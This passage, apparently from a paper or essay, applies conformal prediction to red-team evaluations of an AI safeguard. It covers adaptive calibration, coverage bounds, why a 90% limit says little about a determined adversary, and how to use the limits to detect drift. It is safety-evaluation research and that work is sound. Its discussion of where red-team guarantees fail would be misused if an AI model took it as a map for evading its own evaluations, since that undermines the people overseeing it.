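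The adaptive rule needs a steady supply of outcomes. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) applies a similar rule to five-day temperature forecasts, each of which can be checked against a measurement five days later. A red team gets one outcome per session, so six scores take 36 hours of attacking and 48 take 288.

The permitted miss rate can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1, so adding up its updates shows that after T outcomes the observed miss rate differs from a 10% target by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT). With γ = 0.05, this bound is 47.5 percentage points after 40 sessions. Reducing it to five points takes 380 sessions, or 2,280 hours.

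Larger steps adapt faster but are less stable, as *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes. With γ = 0.05 and a fixed set of 40 calibration scores, two misses in a row lower αₜ from 10% to 1%. Forty scores are too few for 99% coverage, so the range becomes the whole severity scale for the next three sessions.

### The determined adversary

A more basic objection is that a guarantee for sampled sessions does not cover a determined adversary. A 90% limit allows one session in ten to exceed it by any amount, and an adversary looks for those sessions. If 10% of sessions exceed the limit, someone who tries ten independent scenarios has a 65% chance of exceeding it at least once. An adversary who finds a working attack can repeat or publish it, and later attempts then no longer resemble random draws from the team's list.

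The weighted bound gives no useful guarantee for an adversary whose methods have nothing in common with the sampled sessions. Every dᵢ can then be as high as 1, and with 40 equally weighted sessions the bound guarantees no coverage. Setting the weights to zero would remove the loss of coverage, but the range would be the whole scale from 0 to 100. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a case unlike all the earlier data.

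The objection is correct, and running more sessions of the same kind doesn't resolve it. It means the team can't read a 90% limit as a 90% chance that the system is safe. The limit is still useful for narrower questions if the team states which scenarios, attackers and time limits it sampled. For example, a developer can compare two versions of a safeguard by drawing the attackers and scenarios for both from the same pools. The comparison may not hold for an adversary, but it shows whether an update helped against the attacks the team knows how to run.

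The team can also use the limit to detect changed conditions. Suppose it sets a 90% range from 40 independent sessions, and four of the next ten outcomes fall outside that range. If nothing had changed, this would happen only about 2% of the time, even allowing for an unlucky calibration set. The team has good reason to look for a new attack technique, an unannounced update or a different mix of attackers.

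Bad results generalize to real adversaries better than good ones do. If hired attackers cause severe harm in a fifth of their six-hour sessions, an adversary with the same skills and more time can probably do at least as well. If they cause none, an adversary may still succeed with a method the team didn't try. A developer can therefore treat a poor limit as a reason to delay a release, but a good one is not enough to show that the system will withstand a determined attack.
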